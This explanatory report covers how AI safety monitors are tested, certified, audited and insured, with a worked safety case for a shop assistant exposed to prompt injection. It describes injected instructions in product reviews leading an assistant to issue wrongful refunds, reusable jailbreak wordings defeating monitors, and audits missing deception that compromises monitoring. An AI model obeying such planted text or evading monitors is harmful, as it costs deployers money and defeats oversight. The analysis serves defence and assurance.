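An outsider needs the developer's cooperation to test a monitor that is not on sale, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The developer may reasonably worry about revealing how the monitor works. The tester doesn't want to reveal the test prompts, because the developer could train on them. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment that limits what each side can see, might satisfy both. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for evaluating AI.

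#### What a safe harbour would need to cover

A vendor's terms can forbid attacking its product or publishing comparisons with rival products. A researcher who breaks such terms risks a lawsuit as well as a closed account. One remedy is a safe harbour, a vendor's public promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. The rules might require testers to register the account they use, avoid customers' data, and report serious flaws privately before publishing them.

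The promise would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits. A researcher whom Larkfield has promised not to sue still can't finish the test if an automated system closes their account. Larkfield also shouldn't decide alone who qualifies, because it could turn away its critics. A university or a public body could vet applicants instead.

The argument against a safe harbour is that attackers might pose as researchers to get one. Vetting reduces this risk, and attackers can already open ordinary accounts. Vendors may also fear that publishing a working attack will endanger their customers. That is a good reason to delay publishing the attack, but not to forbid publishing error rates, which are of very little use to an attacker.

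Until vendors offer such promises, a paying customer has more leverage than a researcher. The online shop could refuse to sign unless the contract lets the shop and anyone it hires attack the monitor and share the results.

### The precedent of anti-malware testing

Antivirus vendors have argued with testers over the same questions for years. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit dating from 2008, includes both vendors and testers. Its stated purpose is to improve anti-malware testing, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. AMTSO adopted its first testing standard in May 2018. MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy* says 20 security vendors worked on the standard together.

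AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of eight products under the standard by the laboratory MRG Effitas. The laboratory posted its test plan publicly and notified the vendors on 20 May, began testing on 26 May, and published the results on 24 August. The record gives each product's version number. Only two of the eight vendors chose to become participants, but the laboratory tested all eight products.

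In its guidelines, AMTSO (2016) also asks vendors to tell testers about changes that could disrupt a test in progress, such as new log formats or default settings. Partway through one large test, several products switched from pop-up windows to a different style of notification, and the testers had to rebuild their set-up. A monitor vendor could disrupt a test in the same way by changing the format of its monitor's verdicts.

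#### The NSS Labs dispute

In September 2018 NSS Labs, a testing company that took part in AMTSO's work, sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. Its central accusation was that the vendors unfairly allowed only organisations that complied with AMTSO's standard to test their products, as Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO* reports. NSS Labs also alleged that vendors had threatened to stop doing business with testers who voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Multiple Cybersecurity Vendors*.

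According to TechTarget, NSS Labs also alleged that restrictive licences prevented it from legally buying products for public tests. The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices* adds that the licences allegedly restricted comparative testing by independent organisations.

The case did not settle whether any of this was true. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, the court dismissed the complaint in August 2019 because it failed to state a legal claim. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October and withdrew it on 3 December, while the defendants were asking the court to dismiss it too. NSS Labs (2019) said it had withdrawn "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, and maintained that when it sued it had evidence of vendors conspiring to avoid independent tests.

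NSS Labs had its own interests, since it sold tests and the standard would have constrained how it ran them. Vendors also have a legitimate reason to want notice of a test, because testers make mistakes. For example, Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label may have affected the model's score in one of the guard-model studies, and a developer that saw the plan in advance could have explained the label. But a standard is hard to trust if the companies under test wrote much of it and can withhold their products from anyone who doesn't follow it.

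#### Where the comparison breaks down

Antivirus products and monitors both screen material that attackers have designed to get past them. Both change often, and most buyers can't judge either by themselves. Monitor vendors are therefore likely to face similar commercial pressures, and they could use their terms of service to restrict testing, as NSS Labs alleged antivirus vendors did with their licences.

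Antivirus testing and monitor testing are less alike technically. A laboratory can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch whether it steals passwords or encrypts the disk. Whether a message is harmful often depends on a policy and the application, so two monitors can disagree without either being faulty. An organisation like AMTSO could standardise how testers behave, but for monitors it would also need some agreement on what counts as a correct answer.

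The vendor also has more control over a hosted monitor than over software on a laboratory's own computers. It can see the test prompts as they arrive, and could apply stricter settings to the tester's account without anyone noticing. Many antivirus products also consult the vendor's servers, so the difference is one of degree. But the vendor's greater control makes advance notice riskier, because the six days between notice and testing in the MRG Effitas example would be ample time to adjust a monitor's threshold.

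Monitor testers could therefore copy the public test plan, the record of versions, and the practice of testing vendors who decline to participate. But they should keep the prompts secret and run at least part of the test from an account that the vendor can't identify.

### The UK's attempt to build up outside testers

The UK government published its roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It covers AI systems in general, not monitors in particular, and identifies four barriers: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and weak incentives for innovation. According to the roadmap, buyers find it hard to judge existing certificates in AI assurance, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues one.

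To raise quality, the government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms. It chose to start with people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. One worry was that certified processes would be slow to change while good practice was still developing. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about an older scheme for security products, where certification took six months to a year on average.

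The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, so even if everything in it succeeds, buyers will get better-qualified testers but no official mark showing that a monitor works.

Progress since then has mostly been in setting up institutions. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. DSIT (2026), the department responsible, awarded the laboratory a four-year contract worth £10.5 million before tax. That is close to the £11 million announced for the whole AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which includes the centre. Under the roadmap, the fund was to open for applications in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an industry event in late September, still described it as about to open.

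NPL's Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). It held its official launch on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* says the work will include methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying its uncertainty. Monitor tests need both because their results depend heavily on how harm is defined and how accurate the judge is.

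In June 2026 the government also launched a consortium to develop a profession of AI assurance. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and its members include UKAS and BSI. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need. Some members have a commercial interest in the outcome, since BSI sells audits and BCS could run a professional register.

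The map of information matters most for monitors. If it listed version numbers, past test results and permission to attack the monitor as things a vendor should give testers, a buyer could cite it in negotiations. But the government plans to turn the map into best-practice guidelines and has promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into effect, so for now a vendor can still refuse.

### Private testers or public ones?

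The main argument for private testers is that there are far too many monitors for anyone else to cover. Mindgard says hundreds are on the market, while BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues believe is the broadest comparison so far, covers 33. Private firms can also test a monitor inside a particular customer's application under a confidentiality agreement and retest it after every major update, which few public bodies could do for a customer such as an online shop.

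The main weakness of private testing is that the client usually controls the report. If the vendor is the client, it can commission several tests and publish the best. Suppose a monitor truly catches 90% of attacks, and its vendor, Larkfield, pays five firms to test it with 100 attacks each. Even if every firm does honest work, the best of the five results will average about 93.5% by chance alone. If some firms use easier attacks than others, the best result will overstate the monitor's catch rate even more.

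A deployer that pays for the test has no reason to hide a bad result from itself, but it has little reason to publish the result either, so several deployers may each pay to find the same flaw. An industry group could prevent this duplication by sharing the cost and the report among its members.

Public testers can publish everything and have no client to please, but they are vulnerable to political pressure, as Britain's AISI found in September 2026. AISI tests advanced models before their release, but it relies on the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand access. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits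 Times, 2026) reports that the administration later dropped the request. AISI had lost access for 17 days.

That dispute was about frontier models, and a small monitor vendor is unlikely to attract the White House's attention. But any public tester without legal powers also depends on vendors' cooperation, and the vendors with the weakest products have the most reason to refuse. Public bodies also have other priorities. The roadmap describes AISI as focused on security risks from advanced AI, not on assurance across the whole market.

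In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms, at first for government work and critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. AISI already publishes Inspect, a free testing tool used by institutes in several other countries. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and the plan goes further than the government thought practical in 2025.

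This kind of division of labour is probably the best option for monitors, with deployers paying private firms to attack them frequently and a public body checking that the firms are competent. The check should include a practical test as well as paperwork. A public laboratory could build a monitor with 20 known weaknesses, give it to each firm for a week, and publish how many each firm found.

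## How could assurance of one AI overseeing another be structured?

If a language model checks the shop's assistant, something has to check that model too. A second language model could do this, but the shop would then need a reason to trust that one as well. This chain of checks can end with a check that does not depend on a language model's judgement, or at a point where the remaining mistakes would do so little harm that the shop can accept them.

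### Where the checking can stop

People can label a sample of messages and compare their labels with the monitor's verdicts. With 900 harmful messages, a tester can estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, however many messages the monitor screens. If two people each spend a minute on every message, the labeling takes 30 hours of work in total. The same exercise would take far longer for a coding agent, because a person may need an hour to work out whether one command was dangerous. People also get tired and disagree about borderline cases, and their existing labels are little help against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

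Fixed rules in ordinary code take less computing power to run. The shop's software can refuse any refund larger than the price of the order. This check compares two numbers and doesn't use the product review, so nothing written in the review can change the result. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and many harms, such as bad medical advice, can't be detected by comparing numbers. Yang's 174 pattern-matching rules, for instance, missed more than half of the actions in an unfamiliar set. Rules that search text for suspicious phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can rephrase.

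The shop can also limit what the assistant is able to do. Nobody can trick an assistant into issuing refunds if it has no refund tool. With a daily cap on automatic refunds, a trick may still work, but the loss stays small. This is the most dependable place to stop, because the limit holds even if the monitor misses everything. However, limits make the assistant less useful, since staff must handle refunds that it could have handled. Limits also tend to loosen as managers add tools, and they don't prevent harm from what the assistant says.

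How much the shop has to rely on the monitor therefore depends on the application. Code and refund caps can contain most of the damage from a refund assistant. An assistant that discusses medicines has no equivalent cap, so the evidence that its monitor works has to come mainly from human labels. A second model could still help by choosing which conversations people read first, as long as they also read some it didn't choose.

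### A layered scheme for one monitor

None of the certificates described earlier would give the shop an independently measured detection rate for its monitor. Existing standards for laboratories and product certifiers could support a scheme that provides one.

The scheme would start with a claim precise enough to test. Larkfield might claim that version 4.2 of Larkfield Screen, on its default settings, flags at least 90% of prompt injections in English product reviews and at most 0.5% of harmless reviews. A claim like "protects against prompt injection" would be hard to test because it leaves out the version, the kind of text and both error rates.

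A laboratory would then test the claim. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to use valid methods, evaluate measurement uncertainty and, where possible, compare its performance with that of other laboratories. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so a laboratory already accredited for other products would need its accreditation extended before it could issue accredited results for monitors.

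When a laboratory declares that a product meets a requirement, the standard also requires it to document how it accounted for uncertainty. Suppose Larkfield Screen flags 276 of 300 injections, or 92%. The margin of error is about three points, so the true rate could be below the required 90%. A laboratory might pass the monitor on the measured figure alone, or it might require the whole margin to lie above 90%. The monitor would fail under the stricter rule, although 92% on 1,000 injections would pass. A buyer therefore needs to know which rule the laboratory used.

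ISO/IEC 17025 suits fixed tests better than adaptive attacks. For adaptive attacks, a laboratory could still standardise how experienced the testers are, how many hours they have and how much access they get to the monitor's verdicts. It could also report how long each successful attack took to find.

Next, a product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 would compare the laboratory's report with the claim. Someone who took no part in the evaluation would decide whether to issue a certificate for that version and use. To "avoid double tests" (ISO, 2025), the certifier could rely on Larkfield's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for change control and complaints handling, but not for the detection rate.

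#### Changes and incidents

A certificate for version 4.2 has limited use once Larkfield releases version 4.3. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Their examples of small changes with large effects include relaxing a filter's threshold and swapping in a different safety classifier. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and that its status drop automatically when one of them changes.

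For Larkfield, retraining the model would require a full laboratory test. Changing the threshold would require at least a rerun of the fixed tests, because the threshold affects both error rates. Redesigning the dashboard would require no new tests. If the shop lets its assistant send gift vouchers, the certificate may no longer cover the way the shop uses the monitor, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

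Larkfield would also have to report successful attacks to the certifier and to its customers, and the certifier would need the power to suspend or withdraw the certificate. The shop's software should be able to check the certificate's status automatically, since staff won't check it by hand every day. If Larkfield lost its certificate whenever it reported an attack, it would have a good reason to hide attacks. The certifier could instead suspend certificates for concealment or slow repairs, and tolerate an isolated bypass that Larkfield reports and fixes promptly.

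*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a US database of AI incidents modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. Larkfield's customers could then learn of an attack that had worked on a rival's monitor.

The regress also applies to institutions, because somebody has to check the laboratory and the certifier. Accreditation bodies do this, and they review one another. For audits of advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues want a stronger check, an "auditor of auditors" that could have a second firm repeat an audit and revoke the credentials of a firm that did poor work. Its legitimacy would come partly from government approval of its standards, so the chain of oversight would end with a public authority.

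### Assurance cases

Even with a good certificate, someone has to work out what a 90% detection rate means for the shop. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions that link depends on. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for the shop's refund assistant would therefore not apply to a bank's.

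A safety case can be an argument that a system is unable to cause a particular harm or that safeguards will prevent it. If a shop's assistant has no refund tool, the shop only needs to argue that the assistant can't issue improper refunds. Once the assistant has the tool, the shop has to argue that its safeguards work, and the monitor's error rates become part of the case.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of this second kind. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The safeguards include monitors on inputs and outputs, training the assistant to refuse, and account bans. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise the risk above a fixed threshold, and makes three supporting claims:

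- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
- The risk from that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The claim about the pathway takes the most work to support. The developer has to show that its tests don't understate the risk over the coming month, that the current risk estimate is below the threshold, and that it can correct a problem within a month of noticing it.

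#### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's) and plots how many requests each tester has completed against the hours spent.

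Testers who kept losing accounts to bans would spend little time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A different red team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer sets the penalty based on that time.

The model turns this effort into risk by assuming that safeguards slow an attacker down without otherwise changing what the attacker does:

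p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number that a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success, after a given time, without and with safeguards. An attacker who faces safeguards thus gets just as far as one who doesn't, but later. The yearly risk is

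a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are prepared to keep trying. The developer calculates this for the protected assistant and for a world without the assistant, and subtracts the second from the first. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong success function, evidently by mistake.)

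As an illustration, suppose ten novices try each year, and each has a 10% chance of success if they finish the necessary work.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Protected assistant, with 60 days spent on evasion | 120 | 2 | 0.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.9 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.1. The safeguards don't have to be unbreakable, because most of the benefit comes from people giving up.

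#### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model" with very uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Expert judgement is the only evidence in the case for several important claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the assumptions are cautious.

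The assumption that attempts are independent is one of the least realistic. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on any request, the 60 days of evasion in the invented example disappear for every novice at once, and the added risk returns to 0.9 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The red team also keeps working after release, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as a real attacker would.

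This reasoning depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. Prompt injection in the shop is one of these threats, because a single planted review could trigger a refund in seconds. The shop can't rely on attackers giving up after two months, so its case needs some other limit on the damage.

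A third-party monitor also splits the evidence between two companies. In Clymer and colleagues' example, one developer runs the assistant and all its safeguards. Here, Larkfield knows how its monitor performs and the shop knows what its assistant can do, but neither knows both. Larkfield would have to supply its part of the argument in a form that the shop could check and build on.

### A short case for a prompt-injection monitor

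Suppose the shop wants to show that prompt injection will cost it an average of less than £6,000 a year in wrongful refunds. Larkfield Screen 4.2 checks every review and tool response, and the software stops automatic refunds once they reach £2,000 in any 24 hours. The figures are invented.

The shop expects attackers to plant 1,000 injections a year. In tests with the monitor off, the assistant obeyed 5% of injections, so 50 would succeed. The monitor misses 10% of all injections but 40% of those the assistant obeys, because the two models share some weaknesses. That leaves 20 successful injections, which at £60 each would cost £1,200.

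The shop also expects that twice a year an attacker will find a wording that works every time and use it until someone notices. If staff notice within 24 hours, the refund cap limits the loss to £2,000 per attack, or £4,000 a year. This brings the total to £5,200 a year, so the claim holds if the figures are correct.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, a method in which engineers build and check a case by trying to eliminate its defeaters. The shop's case has at least one defeater for every claim.

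| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor in use is the one that the laboratory tested | Version and settings in the shop's logs | Larkfield updates the model without changing the version number |
| The monitor sees every review and tool response | Test injections planted at each point | A developer pastes reviews into the system prompt, which the monitor doesn't screen |
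| The monitor misses at most 40% of the injections that fool the assistant | Laboratory test on 200 such injections | Attackers adopt a technique that the test didn't include |
| Attackers find a reusable wording at most twice a year | Hours that a red team needed to find one | A wording that worked on another shop spreads online |
| Wrongful refunds cannot exceed £2,000 in 24 hours | Tests of the refund code | A manager raises the cap before Christmas |
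| Staff notice an attack within 24 hours | An unannounced drill | The wrongful refunds look like ordinary ones |

The total depends much more on how quickly staff notice each reusable wording than on how many injections the monitor misses. If the monitor missed 80% instead of 40% of the injections that fool the assistant, the total would rise to £6,400, slightly over the limit. If staff took a week to notice each reusable wording, it would rise to £29,200. The shop would therefore gain more from reviewing refunds daily than from a better monitor.

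The figure of two reusable wordings a year has the least evidence behind it, and it is also the one to which the monitor could make the most difference. A monitor that takes a skilled tester 150 hours to beat will probably deter more attackers than one that takes two hours. The refund cap also helps, because few people would spend 150 hours to gain £2,000. But the shop would be guessing how many would, much as the experts do in Clymer and colleagues' model.

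The case also covers only refunds. An injection that made the assistant reveal customers' addresses would not add to the £5,200, so the shop would need a separate argument about personal data.

The writer of an assurance case tends to believe it, so someone else should look for the defeaters the writer missed. This is slow work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes prompting a language model to do part of it, but describes keeping a human involved as crucial. Without that person, the argument for trusting one language model would be checked only by another.

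### How much an auditor gets to see

Outsiders can check some of these claims only if Larkfield opens its records. The most detailed recent proposal on access is by Brundage and colleagues. AVERI, a US non-profit that promotes AI auditing, led the work, which defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
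|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; queries to several versions of a system, with safety classifiers on or off | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews, safeguards removed on request | Problems in areas that the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
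| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

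The proposal does not directly address deployers further down the supply chain, such as the shop, but parts of it would suit a monitor well. AAL-1 includes the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off, which a tester needs to separate the monitor's contribution from the model's. At AAL-2, auditors also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. That would establish whether Larkfield's spreadsheet of test results was honest and whether it described the current version. AAL-3 and AAL-4 mostly address threats such as secret training runs, which are not the main worry with a small monitor vendor.

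Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures of success, and companies to promise not to keep or train on the test prompts. Auditors could plant distinctive marker text among the prompts to check later whether a company had broken its promise. These steps would help in auditing monitors, though Larkfield could not grant full access if it had built its product on another company's model.

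AVERI may have a conflict of interest, because its funders include AIUC, according to The Decoder, and AIUC stands to gain from wider auditing. Two of the paper's authors also work at AIUC. However, the paper states what each level would fail to detect, which suggests it is not purely promotional.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that an act signed on 6 July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Wilson Sonsini, the requirement starts in 2028 at the earliest, and developers must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The act covers large developers of advanced models, so a company that only sold monitors would not normally have to comply. The act could still help indirectly by creating more firms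 that know how to audit AI.

### What insurers could add

An insurer that pays for a monitor's failures has a financial reason to find out how well the monitor works. It could refuse cover unless the vendor keeps its certificate current, or charge less if the deployer caps refunds. It would also see claims from many customers, including claims for failures that a shop would rather not publicise. The CSIS paper gives earlier examples of insurers raising safety standards. Fire insurers founded the association that writes many US fire codes, and car insurers funded crash tests.

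So far, many insurers have instead sought to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. It says that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety measures they claim to have exist, so they can't price the risk. Independent test results for monitors would give insurers some of this information, and CSIS recommends that governments license organisations to do this kind of verification. Insurers won't necessarily develop it themselves, since by CSIS's account cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security.

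A few insurers offer cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, which it evaluated itself. Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports.

A vendor that pays for its monitor's misses has a strong reason to reduce them. But it may not have to pay when the monitor blocks an honest customer, so it might set the monitor to flag almost anything doubtful. A deployer buying such a monitor would need a contract that also limits false positives. The deployer should also keep its own records of what happened, because the vendor would both decide whether the monitor failed and pay the claim.

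Data from an evaluator that is also the insurer is no longer independent, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The article also reports no public demonstration that test results predict the frequency or size of losses. Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, considers current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting, partly because most benchmarks score models on fixed tasks. An insurer could start to gather the missing evidence by recording each customer's monitor, version and settings alongside that customer's claims, but useful figures might take years to accumulate.

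Insurers also face the risk that one failure hits many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a £10,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer would expect to pay about £100,000 a year and would almost never pay more than £200,000. If all the shops use the same monitor and one wording defeats it everywhere, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and £10 million in the hundredth. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt a small insurer. CSIS says no insurer has yet credibly priced this concentration risk. The risk gives insurers a reason to prefer customers who use different monitors, or who have caps that hold when the monitor fails.

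Certifiers' insurance would not fill this gap. ISO requires certifiers of AI management systems to have insurance or an equivalent, but states that this is not product liability. If Larkfield Screen missed an injection, the shop could not expect the insurer of Larkfield's certifier to reimburse it for the refunds.

### Cost, stale certificates and false confidence

Cost is the most obvious objection. Even the cheapest of Brundage and colleagues' audits could exceed a small vendor's yearly profit, and compulsory certification might leave the market to the large security companies that are already buying up their smaller rivals. An audit of one monitor should be cheaper than an audit of a company like OpenAI, and a vendor can spread the cost across its customers. A $300,000 audit comes to $300 each for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but $30,000 each for a new vendor with ten. For low-risk uses,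 such as a shop that can't lose more than £2,000 a day, a laboratory could run only the fixed tests instead of a million-dollar audit. Buyers could reserve the expensive adaptive attacks for applications where a single miss could do serious damage.

Frequent updates are harder to handle. If Larkfield updates its monitor every week and a laboratory test takes two weeks, no certificate will describe the current version. Making Larkfield wait would be worse, because its customers would be exposed to attacks it already knew how to stop. A compromise would be to let Larkfield release each update at once, automatically rerun a fixed set of secret tests, and mark the certificate as provisional until the laboratory finished. The automatic tests would show whether the update had broken something that worked before, but they could easily miss a new weakness. The shop would still have to choose between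 the version with the best evidence and the one with the latest fixes.

There is also no agreement on which changes are large enough to require a new certificate, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues rightly describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", so somebody has to keep paying for it.

False confidence is the most serious objection, because it applies even to a scheme that works as intended. Vendors will train their monitors to pass whatever test certification requires, and buyers will stop asking questions once they see the certificate. Insurance can make this worse. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how insurers guaranteed complex financial products before the 2008 financial crisis, which made those products look safer than they were.

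Secret and regularly changed tests would make the certificate harder to game. The certifier could also print on the certificate the monitor's measured miss rate and the main attacks it wasn't tested against, where a buyer would see them before the logo. This would help careful buyers more than hurried ones. A manager at the shop might still see that Larkfield Screen was certified and raise the refund cap from £2,000 a day to £50,000. Each reusable wording that gets past the monitor could then cost the shop 25 times as much.

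## How can a deployer check a monitor in its own application?

A deployer can test candidate monitors on labelled messages from its own application before it buys one. Afterwards, people can read a random sample of what the chosen monitor lets through. Many companies can afford the initial testing. A Singapore pilot paired 17 companies running AI applications with outside testers, and AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Those tests covered whole applications, not just monitors. The sampling is a running cost, and a busy online shop would probably be more tempted to skip it than the initial testing.

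### Write down what the monitor must catch

The shop first needs a written list of what the monitor must flag and what it must let through, with examples of each. For instance, the monitor must flag instructions hidden in product reviews and requests for another customer's address, but let through messages from a customer who swears about a broken kettle or asks whether descaler fumes are dangerous.

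Without such a list, nobody can say whether a verdict was wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. In a test, the monitor blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. For the same verdicts, its false-positive rate was 3.6% if the policy was to block such messages and 17.1% if the policy was to allow them.

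Telling the monitor what the application is for can also help. When Pal and colleagues gave their monitor only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 87% of attacks but only 14.5% of the harmless requests outside the agent's job. With a list of permitted requests, which they revised once after looking at the errors, it caught 97% of attacks and 93.5% of those harmless requests. The test favoured the second approach, because the researchers had based the labels on the same list of permitted requests. But a shop whose assistant only handles orders can write such a list in an afternoon, so the approach is worth trying.

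### Collect and label local messages

In the Singapore pilot, 13 of the 17 companies had major difficulty finding suitable test data. A shop whose assistant is already running can use real messages. It should draw them at random from several weeks, including a busy period, and remove names and addresses. Two people should then label each message without seeing any monitor's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements.

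A random sample will contain very few attacks, so the shop's staff or a hired tester must write some separately. The shop should report results for the random sample and the written attacks separately. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns that its own monitor's 69% detection rate, measured on a test set built around attacks, is weak evidence of how the monitor performs on real traffic without a separate sample of ordinary messages.

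The shop also needs to keep the messages it uses to adjust a monitor separate from those it uses to test it. Pal and colleagues put near-duplicates and variants of one attack in the same set. Otherwise, the shop might adjust the monitor to catch one planted review and then test it on almost the same review.

An LLM judge could do some of the labelling, but people need to check its work. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries compared a judge's labels with people's labels in ten languages. The labels differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common cause was that the judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

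AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a more careful use of judges, in a test of Singapore's Changi Airport chatbot. The tester adjusted its automated judges over three or four rounds until they matched criteria discussed with the airport. Its staff then manually reviewed a sample of verdicts balanced across topics.

Labelers should know local conditions as well as the language, because a label that is correct in one country could be wrong in another. The Canadian team in the multilingual exercise found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

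### How much local conditions matter

In June 2026, the AI engineering firm ML6 published a test of four companies' monitors at default or nearly default settings (Sendín, 2026, *Inside AI Guardrails*). The test used about 80,000 Dutch prompts. Of these, 37% were harmful, and most of the harmful ones were security attacks such as prompt injections.

| Vendor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
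|---|---|---|
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Microsoft | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| Amazon | 32.7% | 6.9% |

ML6 builds AI systems for companies, so it benefits if readers conclude that choosing a monitor takes expert help. Sendín's biography lists Cisco as a past industry collaborator, and the article ranks Cisco's product first. Neither fact shows that the test was unfair, but a shop should repeat the comparison before relying on the ranking. ML6 did not run the same prompts in English, so its results don't show how much worse the products did because the prompts were in Dutch.

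*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from Singapore's government technology agency, provides better evidence about language. It reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, for several monitors. On Singlish, a local mix of English and other languages, OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0 and Google's monitor 62.5. On Tamil, OpenAI's scored 7.4 and Google's 73.4. A buyer who tested only in Singlish would have thought the two were about equally good.

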